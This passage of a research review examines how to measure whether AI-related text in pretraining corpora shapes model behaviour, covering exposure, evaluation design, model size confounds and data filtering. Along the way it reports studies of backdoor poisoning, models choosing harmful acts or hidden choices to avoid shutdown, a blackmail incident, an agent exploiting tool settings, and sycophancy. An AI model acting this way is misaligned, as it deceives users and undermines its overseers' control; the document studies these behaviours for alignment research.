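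It isn't clear whether to measure the absolute amount of AI-related text or its share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on much more clean text. That suggests the absolute amount can matter more than the share. But a hidden response to a trigger phrase is much narrower than a general tendency to deceive, and *Alignment Pretraining* lists as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text is enough to influence alignment. Researchers should report both measures and be suspicious of a result that appears with only one.

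To calculate exposure, they need to know how much of the training run came from each source:

exposure = T × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

T is the total number of training tokens, w is the share of those tokens that came from a source, and p is the prevalence in that source. Suppose that forums make up 10% of a corpus and that 2% of forum text is AI-related, compared with 0.2% of everything else. A model trained on a trillion tokens in these proportions gets 3.8 billion AI-related tokens. If its developer raises the forums' share of the training tokens to 30%, the model gets 7.4 billion from the same corpus.

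Repeated text has a similar effect. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are duplicates. They attribute the Pile's duplicates to deliberate oversampling of some sources. A tool that counts each distinct document once misses the extra exposure from repeated copies, but one that counts every copy treats ten copies of one story like ten different stories, even though the different stories probably teach a model more. Token counts with and without duplicates are both worth reporting.

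The position of the text in training also matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the base model without added documents chose the misaligned action in 45% of scenarios. Adding about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AIs, spread throughout training, raised this to 51%. Adding only about 0.5 billion tokens during midtraining raised it to 67%, and adding the same amount in a short extra stage at the very end raised it to about 74%. Ranking the three models with added documents by total exposure would put them in the wrong order. A count of only the main pretraining corpus would miss all the added text in two of them.

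### When the corpus is a stand-in

Researchers who can't get a model's exact training text often use a similar corpus instead. Elazar and colleagues list nine corpora alongside models that trained on them, and mark six as inexact matches.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used stand-ins of this kind to study political opinions. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases. They also searched five public corpora for documents on the same cases and had Llama 3 70B score each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). Only the two OLMo models had trained on the corpus examined for them, Dolma. For Llama 3, they used RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the training data of the first Llama model. They listed the pretraining data of GPT-4o and Gemma as unknown.

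The OLMo models' answers correlated with the stance of the documents in Dolma, their training data, at 0.63 and 0.57. But six of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma, correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and a third corpus called OSCAR, so a model's answers can evidently match a corpus it didn't train on. The OLMo correlations alone therefore don't show that the models absorbed the opinions in their training data.

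The researchers suggest that the corpora have similar political leanings. The labels may also have contributed. Llama 3 70B scored the documents and was also one of the eight models under test. If its own leanings affected its scores, any model with similar leanings would appear to match every corpus. Its scores agreed fairly well with human scores on 80 documents (a rank correlation of 0.68), but such a bias is still possible. The same problem could arise if a language model labels the tone of AI-related text, so the labelling model should not be among the models compared.

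### Testing behaviour on equal terms

A base model may not answer a question, because another question is often a plausible continuation. Researchers sometimes drop replies that don't answer the question. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), for instance, asked models to rate themselves from 0 to 10 and excluded replies without a number.

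Dropping invalid replies can distort a comparison. Suppose model A gives 90 valid answers in 100 scenarios, 27 of them misaligned, while model B gives 40 valid answers, 12 of them misaligned. Both score 30% on valid answers, but as a share of all scenarios, A scores 27% and B scores 12%. If B would have made a misaligned choice in every scenario where its reply was invalid, its rate would be 72%. A base model may learn to answer questions from chatbot transcripts, so AI-related text could itself affect the number of valid answers.

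Multiple-choice tests avoid invalid answers because researchers can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to "A" and "B". However, the model gets a score even if it has not understood the question. *Alignment Pretraining* included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to familiarize its models with the format. Released base models have had different amounts of practice with it.

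Some models also favour whichever option comes first. *Alignment Pretraining* used four layouts for each question and presented the options in both orders, which stops this habit from favouring one answer. But a model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50%. If a model chooses by position in a share b of questions and otherwise picks the misaligned action at a rate m, its score is

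score = 0.5b + (1 − b)m

With m at 10% and b at 60%, the score is 34%. A weak model can therefore look much more misaligned than a strong one just because it ignores the content more often. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on unfiltered text had the largest order bias, so its score of 45% may partly reflect that bias.

The instructions given before the question can even change which model looks better. *Alignment Pretraining* tested three released assistants of about 7 billion parameters with different system prompts, the text that tells a model what role to play. They chose the misaligned action at these rates:

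| System prompt | Llama 2 | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering instructions only | 44.1% | 17.3% | 15.2% |
| "You are an AI assistant" | 29.6% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" | 18.8% | 7.7% | 13.3% |

OLMo 3 does better than OLMo 2 in the first row and clearly worse in the last. In a comparison of these two models, AI-related text would seem helpful or harmful depending on the prompt.

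An assistant's behaviour also depends on its chat template, the hidden markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, the post-trained versions of OLMo 2 referred to themselves as an AI in 31–34% of replies with the template and 5–7% without it. A researcher who removes the template to treat all models alike is therefore testing something closer to the base model. It makes more sense to compare base models with each other and assistants with each other, using each assistant's own template.

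The choice of questions matters just as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that found a misalignment rate of 6% on 48 questions its researchers had fixed in advance. The rate was 20% on eight questions they picked afterwards because the answers were interesting.

Questions can also overlap with the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* generated its questions from AI safety articles and textbooks, but wrote its added training documents only for the article questions. Documents about misaligned AIs, spread throughout training, raised the base model's rate of misaligned answers by six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. A released model whose corpus contains the source articles might therefore react to a familiar scenario that would be new to a model trained without them.

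Finally, choosing an action in a written scenario is different from taking it. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its two-option scenarios "reflect propensities rather than execution", since its models were too weak for long tasks with tools. Claude Opus 4's blackmail occurred in a task of that kind. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered fine-tuning data in several ways and measured the results with both multiple-choice questions and Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model probes another in simulated conversations. The same filter did best on both, and randomly discarding half the data did worst on Petri and on most of the multiple-choice comparisons. This agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but the test compared versions of the same model. Released models differ in their skill with tools, and one that fails to avoid shutdown may simply lack the skill to do so.

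Even if all the remaining errors are random, they weaken the observed correlation, which is roughly the true correlation multiplied by how well each measure correlates with what it is meant to measure. If the true correlation is 0.5, and the text measure correlates at 0.7 with real exposure and the test at 0.8 with real behaviour, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. The number of models needed for 80% power then rises from 29 to about 98.

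### A checklist

1. Define AI-related text and its tone in writing before searching any corpus.
2. Label a random sample from each training stage of each model, and check the error rates by hand for every corpus.
3. Count tokens as well as documents, with the same tokenizer throughout.
4. Report prevalence and exposure separately for each stage, with and without repeats.
5. Mark every stand-in corpus, and repeat the analysis without those models.
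6. Compare models at the same stage of training, with each assistant in its own chat template.
7. Fix the questions in advance, vary the wording, system prompt and answer order, and publish the share of invalid answers.
8. Check the ranking of the models on a test in which they act.

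## Differences in model size and length of training

Even if every measurement is accurate, model size can make AI-related text look like the cause of behaviour it does not affect. Larger models usually train on more tokens, and so on more AI-related text in total, even when its share of the corpus is the same. The K2-Horizon models, for example, trained on at least 16 times as many tokens as the Pythia models.

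Large models tend to be recent, and recent corpora tend to contain a higher share of AI-related text. Size also changes behaviour for reasons unrelated to that text. For instance, a larger model can recall more facts and handle longer, more complicated scenarios.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose that behaviour depends on text and size in a simple way:

y = a + βx + γs + e

y is the misalignment rate, x is the percentage of training text that is AI-related, and s is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, which rises by 1 when a model is ten times as large. β is the effect of AI-related text on y at a fixed model size, and γ is the effect of a tenfold increase in size with x held fixed. The constant a is the starting level, and e is everything else that affects y, which we assume is unrelated to x.

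A researcher who ignores size fits a line to x and y alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Substituting the equation for y gives

cov(x, y) / var(x) = β + γ × cov(x, s) / var(x)

The last fraction is also a slope. It measures how much s rises, on average, with each extra percentage point of AI-related text. If we call it δ, then

naive slope = β + γδ

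Statisticians call γδ the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if size has no effect on behaviour or no correlation with the text.

Six invented models show what it can do:

| Parameters | AI-related text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 0.5% | 30% |
| 100 billion | 0.5% | 40% |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | 40% |

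The correlation between the share of AI-related text and misalignment is 0.85. This is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of 0.81 with six models. The fitted line rises by 36 points for each percentage point of AI-related text.

But the text has no effect here, because size alone determines every misalignment rate. A tenfold increase in size adds 10 points, so γ is 10. The logarithm of size rises by 3.64 per percentage point of text, so δ is 3.64 and the bias is 36.4 points, which is the entire slope. Among models of the same size, the slope is zero. For example, the two models with 1 billion parameters have different amounts of AI-related text but the same misalignment rate.

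The bias can also reverse or hide a real effect. If each additional percentage point of AI-related text lowered misalignment by 20 points, the naive slope for models with these sizes and text shares would be −20 + 36 = 16, and the text would appear to raise misalignment. If larger models behaved better instead of worse (γ = −10) and each additional percentage point of text raised misalignment by 36 points, the naive slope would be 36 − 36 = 0, and the text would appear to have no effect.

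Real samples can be just as small, and behaviour in them can follow model size just as closely. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small vision-language models that score fantasy characters, and reports a correlation of −0.96 between the logarithm of size and sycophancy, with a p-value of 0.002, which implies a sample of six models. If AI-related text tracked size in that sample as closely as it does in the table, but had no effect on sycophancy, the expected correlation between the two would still be about −0.82. That is just strong enough to pass as evidence that training on AI-related text makes models less sycophantic.

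### How behaviour changes with size

The direction of the bias depends on the behaviour, because behaviours change with size in different ways. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on three sets of two-choice questions. As size increased, agreement with a user's stated view, mostly on political questions, rose from 61% to 96%. False answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell from 53% to 12%. The share of risky answers to questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction stayed between 37% and 48%, with no clear trend.

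If we treat the first two changes as straight lines, a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points of agreement and removes about 19 points of false answers. With the δ of 3.64 from the six invented models, each percentage point of AI-related text in the training data would appear to add 59 points of sycophancy and remove 69 points of false answers even if the text had no effect, so it would seem harmful on one test and beneficial on the other.

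Canale warns that the Qwen2.5 models also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so these trends across one family are not effects of size alone. The sycophancy result is also based on only 55 distinct questions, asked with many different user profiles.

Some other tests of sycophancy found the opposite, that larger models are less sycophantic. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 post-trained models factual questions along with a user's wrong answer. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, with most of the improvement coming between 1 and 10 billion parameters before it levelled off. In the debates of *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the post-trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters changed sides 2.63 times on average, compared with 0.02 times for the one with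 72 billion. But *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), which used scientific questions, found a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters less sycophantic than one with 72 billion.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Agreeing with someone's politics is different from giving up a correct answer about chemistry, and Canale tested base models while the others mostly tested assistants. A little extra training can also remove the tendency to agree. At 72 billion parameters, two of Canale's three training runs brought agreement down to near 50% with no more than 256 examples. Because the effect of size on sycophancy depends on the questions and the stage of training, a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a standard figure.

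Truthfulness may not change in one direction as models get larger. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared base models within 16 families and found that in most of them, TruthfulQA scores fell with size and then rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon, and two families trained on curated data, Phi and Qwen3, had no dip. OLMo's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both scored 31.1% on TruthfulQA, though the larger model scored 13.9 points higher on a test of common-sense reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found a U-shape in TruthfulQA scores across their 92 models.

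The evidence for an upturn within Pythia is weak, though. Amin puts the turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. Across all eight Pythia sizes, truthfulness and common-sense reasoning correlate at −0.989, which suggests that truthfulness recovers little, if at all, in the largest models. If the U-shape is real in other families, a linear adjustment for size will leave part of the bias in place.

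Tests of self-preservation disagree about the same family. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI faces shutdown and can save itself by doing something harmful. They asked each model for a choice to show users and a hidden "inner" choice to guide its actions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, presented each software upgrade twice, telling the model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. They counted the cases in which it favoured its own side both times. These are the results for Meta's Llama models:

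| Measure | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky hidden choice (Lu and colleagues) | 45.9% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| Risky choice shown to users (Lu and colleagues) | 16.3% | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| Refused to choose (Lu and colleagues) | 0% | 0.1% | 21.0% |
| Favoured its own side in both roles (Migliarini and colleagues) | 66.2% | 28.5% | not tested |

From 8 to 70 billion parameters, the hidden choices got worse while the other two measures of self-preservation improved. (The 70-billion model in the last row is Llama 3.3 and the rest are Llama 3.1, so size is not the only difference there.) At 405 billion, the trends for both kinds of choice in the first test reversed. The largest model has the lowest rate of risky hidden choices when refusals are included in the total, but among the scenarios where it made a choice, its rate is 53%, higher than the smallest model's.

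How a researcher runs a model can affect its behaviour more than the model's size does. Migliarini and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B favoured its own side in 41.6% of scenarios when it reasoned before answering and in 85.6% when they switched reasoning off. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the rate fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. Moving to the 120-billion-parameter version changed the rate only from 54.8% to 51.5%.

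Broader comparisons also show no consistent trend with model size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models' measured preferences were less compatible with having their values changed, whereas *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception tended to decrease with size in open models. The second trend was weak, with size accounting for about a third of the variation.

### When a model cannot follow the scenario

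A weak model may score well because it isn't capable of the bad behaviour. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. The older GPT-3.5 never followed a wrong hint sycophantically, while GPT-5.1 did so in 8 cases. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that on 500 easier problems GPT-3.5's sycophancy rate was 24–32%. It scored perfectly on the hard problems because it couldn't argue from its own working to the wrong answer, not because it was more honest than GPT-5.1.

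Larger models can also behave worse than smaller ones when they use tools. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared the two sizes of gpt-oss and found that in 12.5% of cases the 20-billion-parameter model was safe and the 120-billion-parameter model was not. The larger model read the source code of its tools and found settings to exploit, while the smaller one ran the tools with their default settings and accepted the output. But greater skill doesn't always lead to worse conduct. With Qwen3.6, only the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases, and only the smaller one was safe in 1.2%.

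A model's lack of ability can also look like bad conduct. According to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions right, while random guessing would get about 26%. The model scored below chance because it picked tempting wrong answers, which is hardly evidence that it tends to deceive.

The direction of the error depends on the test format. For example, a small model might understand 30% of scenarios and a large one 90%, with both choosing the misaligned action in 40% of the scenarios they understand. In a test with tools, a confused model usually does nothing harmful, so the small model scores about 12% and the large one about 36%. In a two-choice test, a confused model guesses and picks the misaligned action half the time, so the small model scores 47% and the large one 41%. Although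 both models have the same tendency, the large one looks three times as bad in the first test and slightly better in the second.

One solution is to test understanding first, for example by asking what would happen to the AI in the scenario, and to drop models that fail. Canale used a similar competence screen, but such a screen can remove too many models. When Canale tried to repeat the sycophancy study on five Qwen3 base models, only three passed, which was too few to continue. In a comparison that starts with eight or ten models, losing two would be a serious problem. If the weakest models were also trained on the least AI-related text, dropping them would also reduce the variation in how much of that text the models had seen.

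### Matching on size, compute or ability

A researcher can remove the effect of size by comparing only models with about the same number of parameters. In the example with six invented models, this gives the right answer of zero. But it discards most of the variation in AI-related text. In that example, 73% of the variance lies between models of different sizes.

If each percentage point of AI-related training text raised the misalignment rate by 10 points, and all other factors scattered the rate with a standard deviation of 5 points, an estimate of the slope from three matched pairs would have a standard error of about 20 points, twice the effect itself. The researcher would need about 100 such pairs for 80% power, but only eight base models of about 7 billion parameters have separate corpora.

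Those eight models also differ greatly in length of training. Pythia 6.9B trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and Apertus 1.5 8B on about 19 trillion, more than 60 times as many. If their behaviour differs, the cause could be the extra AI-related text or the extra text of every other kind. Size is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so it could reasonably be grouped with either the smaller or the larger models.

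Models of similar size can behave very differently. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much sycophancy depended on social cues in the prompt and found a wide spread among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The paper suggests that model family and training procedure also matter. Matching models by size does not control for either.

Matching on compute combines size and length of training in one number. A common approximation for the computation used in training is

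C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens) and OLMo 3 7B (about 6 trillion tokens) both come to a little over 2 × 10²³ operations if we round generously, so they would count as a match. But SmolLM3 is less than half the size and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. With the same share of AI-related text, it would have nearly twice the exposure. Compute matching therefore guarantees neither equal size nor equal length of training, and a researcher who wants to isolate the text needs both.

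Comparing models of similar ability deals more directly with the problem that some models can't follow the scenario. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes measuring tendencies such as risk aversion separately from ability, and finds that these tendencies predict differences in performance between systems with similar abilities. Researchers could similarly compare misalignment only among models that understand the test equally well.

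Matching models on ability has two drawbacks. First, some AI-related text is technical material about machine learning, which might improve a model's abilities. In that case ability is partly a mediator, and matching on it removes some of the effect under study. Second, matching tends to pair an old, large model with a new, small one, because newer models need less compute to reach the same benchmark score. The paired models then differ more in age and in everything that changed between their releases.

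### Suites trained on one corpus

The cleanest way to study size is to compare models trained on the same corpus. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so neither the data nor the length of training can explain why the 12-billion-parameter model behaves differently from the 1-billion-parameter one. But, as with K2-Horizon's matched pairs, comparing these models can't show whether AI-related text affects behaviour, because the amount of that text doesn't vary between them and the slope of behaviour on text is therefore undefined.

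Intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, have a similar limitation. If the text is well mixed, a model halfway through pretraining has trained on half of the AI-related text, but also on half of the novels, code and recipes. Exposure to AI-related text rises in proportion to exposure to everything else, so any change in behaviour between checkpoints could come from simply training for longer.

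A researcher could instead compare two suites, such as Pythia and K2-Horizon, at several matching sizes. That would show whether the gap in behaviour between them is similar at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It would still be only one comparison, between suites that differ in both corpus and developer.

The remaining option is to estimate γ within a suite and use it to correct a comparison between families. In the six-model example, a suite would show that a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points, and subtracting 10 × 3.64 from the naive slope would leave zero. The correction works only if size has the same effect in every family, and Amin's turning points suggest that it doesn't, at least for truthfulness. The correction also multiplies any error in γ by δ. If a tenfold increase actually added 13 points in the families being compared, the corrected slope would be off by 11 points per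 percentage point of text, more than the 10-point effect assumed in the power calculation.

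## Differences in filtering, data mixture and date of collection

Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can have trained on very different text. Developers start from similar web crawls, but they use crawls from different years, discard different pages and mix the rest with other sources in different proportions. Each of these choices can change the amount of AI-related text, along with much else in the corpus that might affect behaviour.

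### How a web crawl becomes a corpus

FineWeb, the web corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a good example because its developers documented every step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they reduced 96 Common Crawl snapshots, collected between 2013 and 2024, to a training corpus:

| Step | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Language and basic filters | Adult sites, pages not in English, garbled or repetitive text | 36 trillion |
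| Deduplication | Near-copies of pages within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Pages with little punctuation, many repeated lines or mostly short lines, among others | 15 trillion |
| Quality classifier (FineWeb-Edu only) | Pages with a low score for educational value | 1.3 trillion |

Even simple filtering rules could change the amount of AI-related text. One rule deletes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Chat logs and film scripts often have short lines, so the rule might remove conversations with chatbots and scenes with robots more often than essays about them.

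Deduplication affects how many times a model trains on the same story. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, so an older copy disappeared if a newer snapshot contained the same page. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots. When they trained models on the two parts of a 2013 snapshot, the 10% they had kept produced a worse model than the 90% they had removed, because it had more adverts and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a robot story that stayed online for a decade may appear in FineWeb many times, whereas a corpus deduplicated as a whole would have one copy.

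Other developers filtered differently. According to Penedo and colleagues, the web portion of the Pile excludes pages too unlike those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Dolma's developers used a toxicity filter. If that filter made OLMo more polite than Pythia, a researcher who looked only at AI-related text might attribute the difference to Dolma's chatbot transcripts.

### What quality classifiers keep

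A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page so that the developer can keep the pages with the highest scores. To build FineWeb-Edu's classifier, Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on school-level knowledge because it might otherwise favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept every page that scored at least 3. A clear introduction to neural networks would probably pass this filter more easily than a technical paper on deceptive models or a forum argument about whether AI will kill everyone.

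*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the DCLM classifier, by contrast, as a simple model of word pairs that identifies text resembling a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The classifier might therefore give high scores to chatbot transcripts and to human writing that sounds like a chatbot.

Wettig and colleagues measured how both filters change the content of a corpus. They took 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already deduplicated and cleaned with simple rules, and labelled every page by topic and by format. They then used each classifier to select the best-scoring 30 billion tokens. Some of the largest changes were in categories where AI-related text is likely to appear:

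| Share of the corpus | Before | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Topic: games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Format: knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Format: news articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Format: comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
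| Format: creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

The DCLM filter left four times as much creative writing in the corpus as the FineWeb-Edu filter did, and nearly three times as much text from comment sections. Penedo and colleagues similarly found, when they compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, that the classifier increased the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about film and theatre.

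Neither study counted AI-related text, but an invented example shows how filtering could affect it. Suppose that 2% of creative writing is about an AI that behaves badly, 1% of knowledge articles and academic writing is neutral text about AI, and no other format mentions AI. With the shares in the table, AI-related text would make up 0.10% of the corpus before filtering, 0.28% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 0.23% after the DCLM filter. The two filtered corpora would contain similar amounts of AI-related text, but stories about badly behaved AIs would make up 9% of that text after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 48% after the DCLM filter.

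This example assumes that a filter keeps AI-related pages at the same rate as other pages of the same format, which may be badly wrong for DCLM. Wettig and colleagues reproduced each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category. This achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's, so most of the DCLM filter's benefit comes from which pages it selects within a category. Labelling random samples from before and after filtering would show what a filter does to AI-related text.

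The filters also change what models can do. In the same experiments, with models of about a billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 30.3% to 34.3%, but lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.5% to 56.0%. The DCLM filter raised both, to 33.4% on MMLU and 59.0% on HellaSwag. Penedo and colleagues found larger gains with longer training. Their FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and their FineWeb model scored 46%.

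A developer who filters training data for educational text may get both more explanatory text about AI and a more capable model. If more capable models behave differently because they understand misalignment scenarios better, behaviour will correlate with the amount of AI-related text across models, even if that text has no effect.

Quality classifiers rate pages differently, so recording only whether a developer used one isn't enough. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one Common Crawl snapshot. Only 368 of the top 1,000 websites were the same for both.

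A classifier can also learn something its developers didn't intend. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that scored short texts higher because its examples of good text were shorter than its examples of bad text. A filter like that would remove novels about robots and keep brief chatbot answers. The same paper found that such filters work mainly by discarding the worst text, and that the remaining text does not closely resemble the examples of good text. The text that the DCLM filter keeps may therefore resemble GPT-4's conversations less than the filter's design suggests.

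Some developers change the filter during training. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Solar Open model trained on the top 50% of text by educational score in one phase and the top 35% in a later one. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, reports that the developers used quality scores to decide both whether to keep a document and how often to sample it. One prevalence figure for the whole corpus would not reflect either practice. Both could matter because, in *Alignment Pretraining*, AI-related text had a larger effect when it came late in training.

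### More of one kind of text means less of another

The shares of a training mixture add up to 100%, so the effect of extra AI-related text depends on what it replaces.

Suppose that the misalignment rate y depends on the shares of k kinds of text:

y = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + bₖsₖ, where s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ = 100

Each s is a share in percentage points, and each b is the contribution of one point of that kind of text. If a developer adds Δ points of AI-related text and removes Δ points of kind j, the rate changes by

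(b_AI − b_j) × Δ

The result always depends on a difference between two contributions. No amount of data can determine b_AI by itself, because adding 1 to every b and subtracting 100 from a gives the same predictions for every possible mixture. If a researcher enters all the shares into a regression, the software either fails or drops one of them. If it drops code, the coefficient on AI-related text is the effect of replacing code with AI-related text.

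Here is an example with two corpora. A developer starts with a mixture that gives a misalignment rate of 20%. One point of AI-related text adds 2 points to the rate, one point of forum text adds 3, and one point of code lowers it by 1. The developer then makes two new corpora, P and Q, with the same extra AI-related text:

| | Original | Corpus P | Corpus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related text | 1% | 3% | 3% |
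| Code | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Forum text | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Other text | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Misalignment rate | 20% | 26% | 18% |

In corpus P, the extra text replaced code, and the rate rose by 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 points. In corpus Q, it replaced forum text, and the rate changed by 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 points. Someone who compared P with the original would conclude that AI-related text is harmful, while someone who compared Q would conclude the opposite. The rates for P and Q also differ by 8 points, although both corpora contain the same amount of AI-related text. Controlled experiments have this problem too, since researchers who filter out AI-related text still have to choose what replaces it, but they can at least report the choice.

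In real mixtures, the effect of a kind of text can depend on how much of it the corpus already has. Liu and colleagues found that a mixture with 15–25% code gave a reasonable balance between language tasks and programming tasks. Removing two points of code from a mixture with 40% might therefore have a different effect from removing two points from one with 10%. They also found that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to score lower on truthfulness. If AI-related text came mostly from the web, it could appear to make models less truthful only because corpora with more of it also had more web text.

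A developer's choice of benchmark can also change the amount of AI-related text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for each benchmark. Science and technology made up 26.3% of the predicted mixture for MMLU and 2.3% for HellaSwag, while home and hobbies made up 1.1% for MMLU and 16.5% for HellaSwag. A developer who chooses data to improve MMLU scores will probably include more explanatory text about AI without considering the subject.

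A higher average score can hide losses in areas that might matter for behaviour. When Wettig and colleagues rebalanced topics to do well on both tests, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 51.6% to 53.7%, but the score on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, fell from 49.9% to 47.8%. A model that is worse at reasoning about people might also behave differently in a scenario about deceiving them.

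### How much the training data matters

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, give some of the clearest evidence that pretraining data shapes models in ways that other parts of the recipe don't. They studied the relationship between two kinds of loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. One was the loss on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. The other was the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. As a model trains, both fall, and together they trace a curve of roughly this form:

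L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

E_train and E_test are the lowest losses the model could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ describe the shape of the curve. If a change to the training recipe moves the model to a different curve, it has changed how benchmark performance changes as the model improves on ordinary text.

The researchers varied the pretraining corpus, the tokenizer and the architecture, comparing Llama models (standard Transformers) with Mamba models, which process text very differently. They could not train every combination, so they compared models that differed in only one of these three factors. They also varied model size, the length of text a model can process at once and the optimisation settings. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own training runs and from public models.

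Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved it only slightly, and the other changes had almost no effect. The results for their Llama models with 417 million parameters, after about 8 billion training tokens, show the difference (lower is better):

| Training corpus | Average loss on ordinary text | Average benchmark loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
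|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| C4, an older web corpus | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 predicted ordinary text equally well on average, but their losses on MMLU were 2.24 and 5.33 respectively. Replacing Llama with a Mamba model of about the same size changed the average benchmark loss by no more than 0.16 for any of the three corpora. Among models matched on size and on how well they predict text, training data would therefore still have a large effect.

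The one exception was some of Hugging Face's public models, which were clearly off the expected curves although they matched on corpus and architecture. The researchers suspect a difference in weight tying, in which a model uses the same parameters to represent its input and output tokens, but they did not test this.

These experiments do show a causal effect, because the researchers trained models that differed in the corpus and little else. But they changed the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu and C4 differ in topic, style, filtering and date, and AI-related text is a tiny part of the difference. The outcome they measured was benchmark performance, and they say it remains an open question whether models on the same curve behave alike. The study makes it more plausible that training data explains a difference in behaviour between two models, but it doesn't make AI-related text a more likely explanation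 than any other part of the data.

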